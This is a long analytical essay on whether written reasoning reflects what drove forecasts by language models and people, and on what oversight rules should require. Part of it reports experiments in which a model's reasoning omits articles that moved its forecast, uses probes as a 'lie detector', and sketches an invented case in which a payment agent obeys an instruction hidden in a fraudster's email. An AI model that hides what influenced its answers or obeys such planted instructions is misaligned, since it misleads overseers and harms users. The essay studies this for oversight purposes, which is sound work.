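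The questions came from the set introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* and require a short answer instead of "yes" or "no". For example, one asks which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts include several news articles, and the model gives an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

In the ordinary condition, the 32B model wrote its reasoning before answering. In the forced condition, the researchers added an empty reasoning section to the prompt and opened the answer field, so the model had to answer immediately. The model answered each question ten times in each condition.

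The forced answer matched the model's most common ordinary answer 67% of the time on the 302 main test questions, and 64% and 56% of the time on two other question sets based on Al Jazeera's news coverage. Stated confidence hardly changed. On the main questions, confidence with and without reasoning correlated at 0.90, and neither was consistently higher. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

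A match of 67% may be about as high as one could expect, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The 8B model answered each question ten times with reasoning, at several settings of randomness. The share of answers that matched its most common one ranged from 66% at the least random setting to 30% at the most random. If the 32B model's answers vary as much, its forced answers match its usual answer about as often as its reasoned ones do.

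The confidence result also counts against the idea that writing out reasons always makes a forecaster more confident. But the prompt asked the model to reason about uncertainty and explained that its reward would be based on a form of the Brier score. A prompt that asked for a story leading to one outcome might well have a different effect.

Sarfati and colleagues then measured the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer, once after an empty reasoning section and once after its own reasoning. On about two-thirds of the questions, reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading answer. Among questions that the model got wrong without reasoning, it gave the right answer with reasoning in only 4% of cases and the same wrong answer in 72%. The two runs were separate, and the model never saw its first answer before reasoning, so the 72% doesn't show it defending a mistake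 it had already made.

The more likely explanation is missing information. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates. The 8B model's results also suggest this. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not.

Applied roughly here, the formula for doctors who reconsider a diagnosis suggests that reasoning corrected few wrong answers and spoiled few right ones. About a third of the forced answers were right. If reasoning corrected 4% of the wrong ones, that would add 2.7 points to accuracy, so a net gain of 1.9 points implies that it also made about 2% of the right ones wrong.

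Written reasoning helped least where the model already favored one answer strongly. Sarfati and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability across answers in the forced run.

| Spread of the forced answers | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| Wide | 9% | 13% |

The gains average about 3 points, slightly more than the overall figure of 1.9, so both are best treated as rough estimates. A simple rule that skipped the reasoning on settled questions cut the text the model wrote by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

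Forced answering shows that the model could usually do without its written reasoning, but the model may still have used the reasoning when it was there. Similarly, a shopper might guess that the bill will be £40 and get the same total by adding up the prices, but would have trusted the sum if it had come to £50. To test whether a model uses its reasoning, researchers could alter the reasoning halfway through, let the model finish, and see whether the answer follows the change.

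### Removing one article and planting another

A faithful rationale should change when the evidence that drove the forecast changes. Sarfati and colleagues tested the 8B model on 354 questions whose prompts contained at least one article. They removed one article at a time, ran each prompt three times, and compared the average stated probability with the average for the full prompt. In 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points.

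They then checked whether the reasoning had changed too. The wording varies from run to run even when the prompt stays the same, so they measured how much the three texts from the full prompt differed from each other. They counted the reasoning as unchanged if the texts written without the article differed from the originals by no more than that amount. By this measure, the reasoning was unchanged in 107 of the 460 comparisons (23%). Across all 1,303 comparisons, the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22.

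In those 107 cases, a reader who saw only the reasoning would probably not have guessed that the article mattered. However, some of the forecasts may have changed by chance, in which case the reasoning didn't omit any influence from the article. If a model's stated probability has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, the averages of two sets of three runs will differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, even with the same prompt.

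The similarity score is also crude because it counts shared words and character sequences. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely affects the score, although it reverses the argument. The measure of influence can miss a changed answer because it uses the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. If removing an article changed the answer from one court to another but left the confidence at 60%, the test would record no effect. The true rate of hidden influence could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

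In another test, the researchers added evidence instead of removing it. For each of 489 questions, they inserted one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the 8B model's prompt. Claude also judged whether the model's reasoning mentioned the article and whether the model accepted it.

| What the 8B model did with the planted article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Followed it and mentioned it | 81.2% |
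| Mentioned it but rejected it | 14.7% |
| Followed it without mentioning it | 2.5% |

When the planted article swayed the model, the reasoning left it out on only 2.9% of questions. This figure isn't comparable to the 23% from the removal test, which is a share of article removals that moved the forecast, not of questions. The planted-article test also counted a question as disclosed if any of its three reasoning texts mentioned the article, whereas the removal test compared wording. And a fabricated article written to mislead stands out more than an ordinary report that slightly supports one side.

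The model disclosed its use of the planted articles, but it followed these false reports on more than four-fifths of the questions, so faithful reasoning did not guarantee accurate forecasts. A reader could have seen from the reasoning which source had led to the forecast, but would still have had to find out that the source was false.

Sarfati and colleagues suggest reading the model's internal activity instead. They trained probes, small programs that use this activity to estimate whether the model's answer will be right. When the 8B model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe's estimates were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But the probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who kept a record of past answers could probably get much of the same benefit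 by treating the model's "93%" as 70%.

Changes in the probe's estimate also correlated with changes in the forecast, at 0.57 across both tests. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. A model that leaves an influence out of its reasoning is not necessarily lying, although Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector". The probe can show that something inside the model changed, but not which article was responsible or whether the model concealed it.

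### Can a rationale be informative without being complete?

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that nobody should expect it to be complete, because billions of parameters contribute to a forecast and no paragraph could list everything that mattered. People also leave things out when they explain their forecasts, yet Karvetski and colleagues found that the reasoning patterns in forecasters' rationales predicted their accuracy. They didn't need to know whether the rationales were faithful to show this.

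A rationale can also contain a claim worth checking. A reader who notices that o3 misapplied its base rate in the egg recall can correct the forecast, whether or not that base rate produced o3's answer.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws, then state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened the three models' average calibration. The gains are some evidence that the reasoning contained useful clues. But looking for flaws will usually lower confidence, which helps any overconfident model even if the flaws are trivial.

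The reply is weaker when a reader wants to know what drove the forecast. Suppose half of all articles change a model's forecast, and the model cites 80% of those and 70% of the rest. An article it cites then has a 53% chance of having changed the forecast, and one it doesn't cite has a 40% chance. These rates are invented, but they show that when a model cites most articles, whether or not they mattered, its citations barely help the reader identify the ones that did.

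Leaving a piece of evidence out of the written reasoning matters most when knowing about it would change what the reader does. If a forecast about a court case depends on an unreliable article that is missing from the model's written reasoning, a reader may check every stated reason, find them all sound, and accept a bad forecast. As of late 2026, people can use a model's visible reasoning to find errors and claims to check, but they can't rely on it to show everything that influenced the answer. To find out whether a particular article mattered, they can remove it and run the model again several times, as Sarfati and colleagues did.

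## How a causal story changes the reader's trust

Most people who act on a forecast can't rerun the model to find out what drove it, so they have to use the explanation to decide how much to rely on the forecast. Researchers study this decision by giving people the same evidence or the same prediction with different explanations. Some of the best-known experiments used mock juries.

### The same evidence in a different order

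Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. It contained 50 statements from the prosecution, followed by 50 from the defence. Each side's statements came either in "story order", the sequence of the original events, or in "witness order", the sequence in which the witnesses had testified, which separated statements about the same event. The table shows the percentage of students who chose a guilty verdict.

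| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Each side did better when it presented its evidence as a story. The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution did this than when only the defence did, although the statements were the same. When both sides used the same order, the choice of order made little difference.

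In an earlier experiment, mock jurors were more likely to say they recognised statements that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including some they had never heard. Those jurors might have chosen a verdict first and made up the story afterwards. The experiment on order is better evidence that stories affect verdicts, because the researchers controlled how easily jurors could construct each story.

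Hastie and Pennington argue in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors are confident in a story when it explains most of the evidence, is complete, consistent and plausible, and has no good rival. Most of these tests are sensible, but completeness is doubtful because jurors often complete a story by inferring motives and missing events, any of which could be wrong. Hastie and Pennington also think jurors give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. Four trial judges who considered the same kind of case spent much more time on both, though this is a very small sample.

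Jurors who heard both sides in story order were more confident than everyone else, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it counts against the idea that a good rival story makes jurors less sure. This group also came closest to an even split, so if one of the two verdicts was correct, at most 59% of them were right, compared with up to 78% in the most lopsided group. Perhaps jurors who found the evidence easy to follow thought they had understood what happened.

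Hearing a weak alternative can even strengthen people's belief in the first story. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. The baseball followers who explained an implausible Florida Marlins victory also stayed confident in their first choice. A forecast presented with a weak alternative could therefore seem better tested than it is.

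### Longer explanations from language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether length alone makes a model's answer more convincing. The researchers showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2 gave to exam and trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, but did not show it to participants.

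The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations. The score was how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the useful information the models had about their own errors.

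A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the long explanations didn't make them better at spotting errors. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. Both scores were low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of the model's real confidence, so the phrases gave readers no information about it.

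People who rate forecasters' rationales also favour long ones. That preference could reflect a real difference between careful and careless forecasters, but here the model gave the same answer at every length.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they could more reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from data they already had, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

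Even with matched wording, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can postpone the decision or ask an expert.

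### A story and a direct text with the same facts

A story often contains more words and details than a plain explanation, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the reader. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of texts that contained the same facts and differed in length by less than 10%. In September 2026, 240 people in an online survey studied two cause-and-effect diagrams. One showed how private tutoring affects exam scores, and the other showed how interest rates affect inflation and unemployment.

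Half the participants read a direct text that named each variable and described its effects. The other half read a story in which characters with a practical goal encountered the same facts one after another. Everyone then answered the same six questions and rated the experience from 1 to 7.

| | Direct text | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87.9% | 91.5% |
| Trust in the causal model | 5.73 | 5.57 |
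| Sense of being in the situation | 5.22 | 5.77 |

Readers of the story made slightly fewer mistakes, but the difference was statistically reliable only in a secondary analysis, not in the main one. The questions were also too easy for a sensitive test. About 184 of the 240 participants answered all six correctly, so the comparison depends largely on the other 56, who averaged about 3.4 correct answers.

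The story helped most with questions about total effects. For example, tutoring affects scores partly by changing how much students study on their own, so comparing only students who study equally misses part of its effect. Readers of the story did about 9 percentage points better on these questions, perhaps because it described each step from tutoring to scores. The advantage was smaller on questions about a common cause, such as economic conditions that push up both inflation and interest rates. There were only two questions of each type, so this pattern needs to be replicated.

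The story made people feel more present in the situation but did not increase their trust in the causal model. Trust was slightly lower with the story, though the difference could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues compared the story with a well-organised text, whereas the mock trial compared a story with jumbled testimony. How easy a text is to follow may therefore matter more than whether it has characters and a plot. Both of Deng and colleagues' texts also stated the causal model's limits, and neither argued for a single outcome, so a one-sided story could still mislead.

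Causal words may matter little when a claim is already believable. Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017), in *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, asked people how well various claims explained the results of invented studies. For highly credible claims, such as a link between anabolic steroids and strength, using a causal phrase such as "leads to" instead of "is associated with" made no difference to the ratings. Ratings depended strongly on whether people already found the claim credible.

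Readers with different experiences may therefore disagree about the same story. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, apply this idea to Simpson's 1995 acquittal on murder charges. In an analysis they describe as speculative, they suggest that many African Americans knew of more cases of police misconduct and so found it more plausible that police had planted evidence.

### Explanations that people find helpful

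People can prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) showed participants 16 cases from an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each case included details such as the person's weight, number of drinks and whether they had eaten, along with the app's decision and a one-line explanation.

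Some participants read causal explanations, such as "Zoe was under the limit because she had drunk little." Others read counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, such as "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more." Another set of participants saw equivalent cases about the safety of chemicals, with technical measurements few people would understand.

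In the first experiment, 177 people then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases. They had rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones, but predicted no better with them. In the second experiment, people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, counterfactual explanations brought their decisions closer to the app's, but causal explanations worked better when the app had judged the situation unsafe. In each case, the explanation that mentioned the bad outcome was more effective.

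Every participant in these experiments received one of the two kinds of explanation, so the results don't show how much people would have learned from the app's decisions alone. They probably learned little, since guessing would match the app half the time. In two more experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's.

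| Task | Alcohol, app right | Chemicals, app right | Alcohol, app wrong | Chemicals, app wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision | 63% | 57% | 43% | 53% |

When the alcohol app was wrong every time, people were right only if they disagreed with it. They were right 57% of the time, close to the 63% they achieved after seeing correct examples. Most people know that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep someone under the limit, so they could reject an explanation that implied it did. They had no such knowledge of the chemicals, and rated the reversed explanations as more helpful for the chemicals than for alcohol. An app that is always wrong is an extreme test, though, and occasional errors would be harder to notice.

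An explanation can describe an AI correctly and still mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. An AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, for example, that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

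For each of nine factors, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether people with that factor would earn more, and whether Tom should acquire it to raise his salary. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, reading the explanations did not change their expectations about who earned more, but it made them recommend the changes more strongly. These included changes such as renting a penthouse, which is more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

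Tešić and Hahn found the effect in two experiments, with 93 and 271 people. In the second, some participants also read a note saying that the AI had learned correlations and that its explanations did not identify the causes of higher salaries. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level given by people who had seen only the prediction. The explanations were accurate about what the AI would predict, so their faithfulness to the model did not prevent the mistake.

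### Following right and wrong advice

Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is a form of over-reliance, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines it. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, so a fair test has to count both. Suppose an AI's advice on yes-or-no decisions is right in a share *a* of cases. If the reader follows a share *f* of the right advice and overrides a share *o* of the wrong advice, then

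share of right decisions = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *o*

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right decisions from 69.9% to 74.6% when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the share fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the advice is right 80% of the time, people would make the right decision 64% of the time without explanations and 67% with them, compared with 80% if they always followed the advice.

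The explanations in that experiment probably improved decisions by making people follow the AI more often, not by helping them tell right advice from wrong. With explanations, people followed right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, and the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. By the formula, the same increases would make decisions worse if the AI were right less than about a third of the time.

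Other results are more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI when its written and visual explanations conflicted, but could be misled further when both were wrong and agreed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants took a fallacy in an explanation, or a conflict with the evidence, as a sign that the AI was unreliable. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and others in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question instead of a causal statement.

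What raises trust in these findings differs from what exposes errors. The evidence is clearest that longer explanations raise trust, because Steyvers and colleagues held the model's answer constant. The mock trial suggests that an easy-to-follow account also makes people more confident. The evidence is less clear for a single chain of causes. Telling only one side's case as a story changed the verdicts, but jurors were most confident after hearing two stories. To catch errors, readers seem to need relevant knowledge, an honest statement of the model's confidence, or details they can check against something outside the explanation.

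Readers will compare those details only if it is worth the effort. A check is worthwhile when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

If one forecast in ten is badly wrong, acting on a bad forecast wastes two hours, and checking catches half of the bad forecasts, then each check saves six minutes on average. A reader who skips a twenty-minute check may therefore be making a sensible choice, even though they will sometimes accept bad advice. Shortening the check to two minutes could reduce over-reliance without making the reader more sceptical.

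Deng and colleagues watched 24 people use explanations in the form of diagrams, direct texts and stories, and interviewed them. Twenty checked details against the direct text, such as whether one variable raised or lowered another. Fourteen compared explanations with each other, with their own experience or with outside evidence. But 22 complained of problems such as length, repetition or jargon, and some coped by searching for keywords or reading only the end. Seven found the characters or plot distracting.

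o3's answer about the egg recall is also easier to check than GPT-4o-mini's. A reader could find o3's misapplied base rate using only the figures in its answer and the date of the recall, but would have to research the department's recent decisions to check GPT-4o-mini's claim that regulators had become cautious.

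## What an explanation requirement in oversight should ask for

An explanation requirement is a rule that a prediction or decision must come with reasons in a stated form. Such a rule could make every forecaster include the kind of figures that made o3's answer easy to check. Some existing rules require reasons and some require a probability, but few require both.

### What current rules demand

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

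The European Commission's *Article 13* covers what the company that develops a system (the provider) must tell the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Under the current wording, deployers must be able to interpret the system's output. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, by what measure, and what could change that accuracy. They need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore probably comply without giving reasons or a probability for any particular output, though a Brier score would fit the accuracy rule well.

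The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The article does not require reasons or a probability. Awareness may not protect people much, since readers often accept wrong advice when they lack the knowledge to spot the error.

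Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III uses but not critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law provides it. An opinion piece that AlgoSoc published before the AI Act was adopted notes that EU data protection law may already contain such a right, in which case Article 86 adds less.

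The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to Annex I systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that these are delays of 16 and 12 months.

It is harder to say when Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, which the amendment didn't change. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so on a literal reading, the right to an explanation would cover almost no systems in December 2026. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. Even in 2028, a bank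 with an old, unchanged credit model might owe its customers no explanation under this article. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A court might read these provisions differently.

American intelligence analysts work under a more demanding rule, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). When they state how likely something is, they have to use one of seven terms, each with its own probability range. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. They should also explain what makes the judgment uncertain, separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment.

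The ranges lose little accuracy in the middle of the scale. A reader who takes the midpoint of "unlikely" (20% to 45%) is at most 12.5 percentage points from the analyst's figure. If that figure was right, the expected Brier score gets worse by at most 0.125², or 0.016. At the bottom of the scale, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous system may need to know which one the analyst meant.

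The directive distinguishes likelihood from "confidence", which is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. The National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that agencies struggled with the 2007 version because it required a level of confidence without defining the levels, so analysts used the term inconsistently. A regulator that asks companies how confident they are could have the same problem.

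| Rule | Reasons for the particular case | Probability | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Only where applicable | No, but measured accuracy | No |
| Article 14 | No | No | No |
| Article 86 | Yes | No | No |
| ICD 203 | Yes | Yes, as a range | Yes |

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

ICD 203 also requires the agencies to review their reports, and the reviewers grade them against the standards for good analysis. The directive notes that clearly worded judgments can later be checked for accuracy, but it doesn't require anyone to score them. Psychologists call grading of this kind process accountability, because analysts answer for how they reasoned, and use outcome accountability for systems where analysts answer for whether they were right. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a 2015 handbook chapter, most real systems mix the two.

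Early experiments favoured process accountability. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared people who expected their procedure to be evaluated, people who expected their results to be evaluated, and people who expected neither. Being accountable for procedure improved judgments in some respects, while being accountable for results didn't help and did some harm. One explanation is that people who worry about their results become anxious but can't do much to improve them unless they know a better method.

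Later work narrowed the finding. In three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not on tasks where the meaning of one clue depends on another. For instance, access to a bank account makes an AI agent much riskier if the agent also reads emails from strangers. Having to justify a judgment seems to help people weigh clues one by one, but not compare a case with ones they remember. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit at all.

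The largest experiment had the opposite result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both, or neither. Forecasters who were accountable for something were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over the ten months. But the process group's explanations were more useful to other people and improved their forecasts. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

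The length of the tournament may explain the difference. These forecasters saw events resolve for most of a year and could adjust, while people in a single laboratory session have little chance to learn from their mistakes. That is a good reason to score forecasts, if there are enough of them to learn from. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made performance worse. Serious incidents with AI systems are rare and partly random, so a regulator shouldn't expect the full benefit that Chang and colleagues found.

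The experiment also gives a reason to require explanations even if writing them doesn't make the writer more accurate. Companies might forecast better if a regulator shared other companies' reasoning with them. Nobody has tested this with regulators.

Someone has to grade the reasoning, though, and human raters give too much credit for length. A language model could do a first pass, and Karvetski and colleagues estimate that scoring a rationale on all sixty of their patterns with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost about two cents. The forecasters in their data wrote between 2011 and 2015 and didn't know that a language model would grade them, but companies would know. They could ask a model to write a rationale that shows every approved pattern, so the scores would probably become less informative once they mattered.

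### The dispute over required explanations

Some critics think regulators should ask for something other than explanations. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

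Rudin prefers models that people can read directly. One example uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain important decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that sell opaque models to report how well a readable one does on the same task.

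The milder rule would be easy to apply to tables of data about defendants or borrowers. It is harder to apply to forecasts from news reports, because interpreting an article takes more than a short list of rules. A forecaster can still make the last step readable, as Cao and colleagues did by having a model multiply odds. Anyone can then check the multiplication, but they can't check where the multipliers came from.

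In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London concludes instead that regulators should insist on evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specified use, and worry less about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. They have also long harmed patients with treatments that made sense in theory.

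In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also doubt that current explanation methods can justify a decision about one patient. Heat maps, for example, colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A map may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature there influenced the model, and a doctor will naturally assume it was the one they would have looked for. The paper accepts that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, and recommends thorough testing on patients from several places.

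These critics agree that a plausible account attached to an opaque model is poor evidence that the model's output is right. Experiments on language models support them by showing that a model's reasoning can stay the same even when removing an article changes its forecast. The critics disagree about the alternative. Rudin would restrict which models people can use, while the others would test whatever model people choose.

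Defenders of required explanations reply that explanations have purposes besides improving accuracy. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people who don't know why they were refused a loan or a job can't challenge the decision. Suppose a credit model is right about 95% of applicants, but a bank turns one woman down because her file contains a stranger's debt. If the bank tells her about the debt, she can have it removed, even though the explanation doesn't make the model more accurate.

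This argument is sound, but it requires more than a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The woman needs to know what really led to the refusal. If the bank wrongly blames her irregular income, she may spend months disputing the wrong thing. An explanation meant to help people contest a decision therefore has to be faithful, and asking readers to rate its clarity won't show whether it is.

The argument also applies less to forecasts that regulators use for planning. A regulator that wants to know how risky an AI system is needs a good probability and a way to check it. If the regulator then shuts the system down because of that probability, the company also needs reasons so that it can contest the decision.

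### An invented case

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read emails from suppliers and prepare payments, which a staff member approves. A regulator wants to know the chance of an incident in the next 90 days serious enough that the company must report it to the regulator. Among 50 similar agents, 4 (8%) had such an incident in their first 90 days.

An analyst at the company writes a causal story in which the managers are pleased with the agent and let it send payments without approval. A fraudster then hides an instruction in an email, the agent obeys it, and the money is gone before anyone notices. Each step is believable, and the analyst puts the chance of an incident at 35%.

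A second analyst divides the next 90 days into three paths that can't overlap and together cover every case.

| Path | Probability of the path | Probability of an incident on that path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets authority to pay without approval | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| It does not, but the company switches it to a new model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Neither happens | 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.02 |
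| Total | 1.0 | | 0.11 |

The second forecast is 11%. If the true rate is 8%, the expected Brier scores are

single story: 0.08 × 0.92 + (0.35 − 0.08)² = 0.147

three paths: 0.08 × 0.92 + (0.11 − 0.08)² = 0.075

The true rate is an assumption. If it were above 23%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, the first analyst would do better. That is unlikely unless this agent is unusually dangerous, because 4 incidents among 50 agents give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%.

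The table also shows that the 35% is higher than the chance of an incident on any of the three paths, so changing the paths' probabilities could not produce it. To defend the 35%, the first analyst would have to argue that one of the paths is more dangerous than the table shows, and the regulator could then ask for evidence of that.

### Recording a probability before the story

A regulator could require forecasters to record a probability before they write any explanation. This is an inference from experiments in which explaining or imagining an outcome made people think it more likely. None of those experiments compared the accuracy of probabilities recorded before an explanation with that of probabilities recorded after one.

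The main benefit would be a record of how much the story changed the forecast. If the first analyst had written 12% before the story and 35% after it, the regulator could ask which facts account for the 23-point increase. Remembering a forgotten fact, such as a plan to remove the approval step next month, might justify a large change, but inventing a fraudster would not.

The rule could also do harm, because people may stick to a number they have already recorded even when writing out their reasons reveals a mistake. Forecasters should therefore be free to give a second number after the explanation, and the regulator should score both. After enough forecasts, the regulator could compare the two sets of scores to see whether writing the explanation helped.

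For language models, the forced answers that Sarfati and colleagues collected are a partial test, and they suggest that asking for a number early reduces accuracy only slightly. Keeping only that number would still be a poor idea when a forecast requires arithmetic. The company should also get the two numbers in separate conversations, so that the second answer isn't just a justification of the first. Unless the company can turn off the model's hidden reasoning, the model may generate a story that nobody sees before it gives even the first number.

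### Starting from a base rate

Researchers have tested telling people and language models to start from a base rate, but seldom as the only advice, and the gains were small at best. Including this advice in an explanation requirement extrapolates from those results.

The explanation should be required to include a count as well as a percentage. From "4 of 50 similar agents in their first 90 days", the regulator can see how much data there is, what counted as similar and what period it covers. The period is easy to get wrong. If the 50 records had each covered a full year, the 90-day rate would be about 2% instead of 8%, assuming a steady risk. Karvetski and colleagues found that attention to timing had one of the largest positive weights in predicting which forecasters would be accurate.

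A company that wants a low number could still look for comparison cases that produce one, such as agents that never handled payments or agents at firms that rarely noticed their incidents. The regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the records itself and choosing the comparison before it sees the company's forecast. This is also an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a regulator that receives incident reports already has half of the data. It would still need to know how many agents had no incident.

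### Asking for a rival story

Psychologists have tested asking for rival stories more thoroughly than anything else on this list. However, considering the opposite and comparing diagnoses helped only some people, and asking language models for a story on each side had no clear effect. In forecasting tournaments, rationales that showed signs of confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) tended to accompany less accurate forecasts, but this correlation doesn't show that the bias made the forecasts worse.

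The requirement should be for one believable rival story, not a long list. In the invented case, the best rival is a dull story in which the staff go on approving payments, they catch two odd invoices, and 90 days pass without a report. Nobody would write this story unless a rule required it, yet something like it happened with 46 of the 50 agents.

The requirement should ask for a probability for each of the two stories, with a total of no more than 100%. Without this check, asking for "alternative scenarios" could inflate every forecast, as scenario writing did for Tetlock's experts.

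### Covering every path

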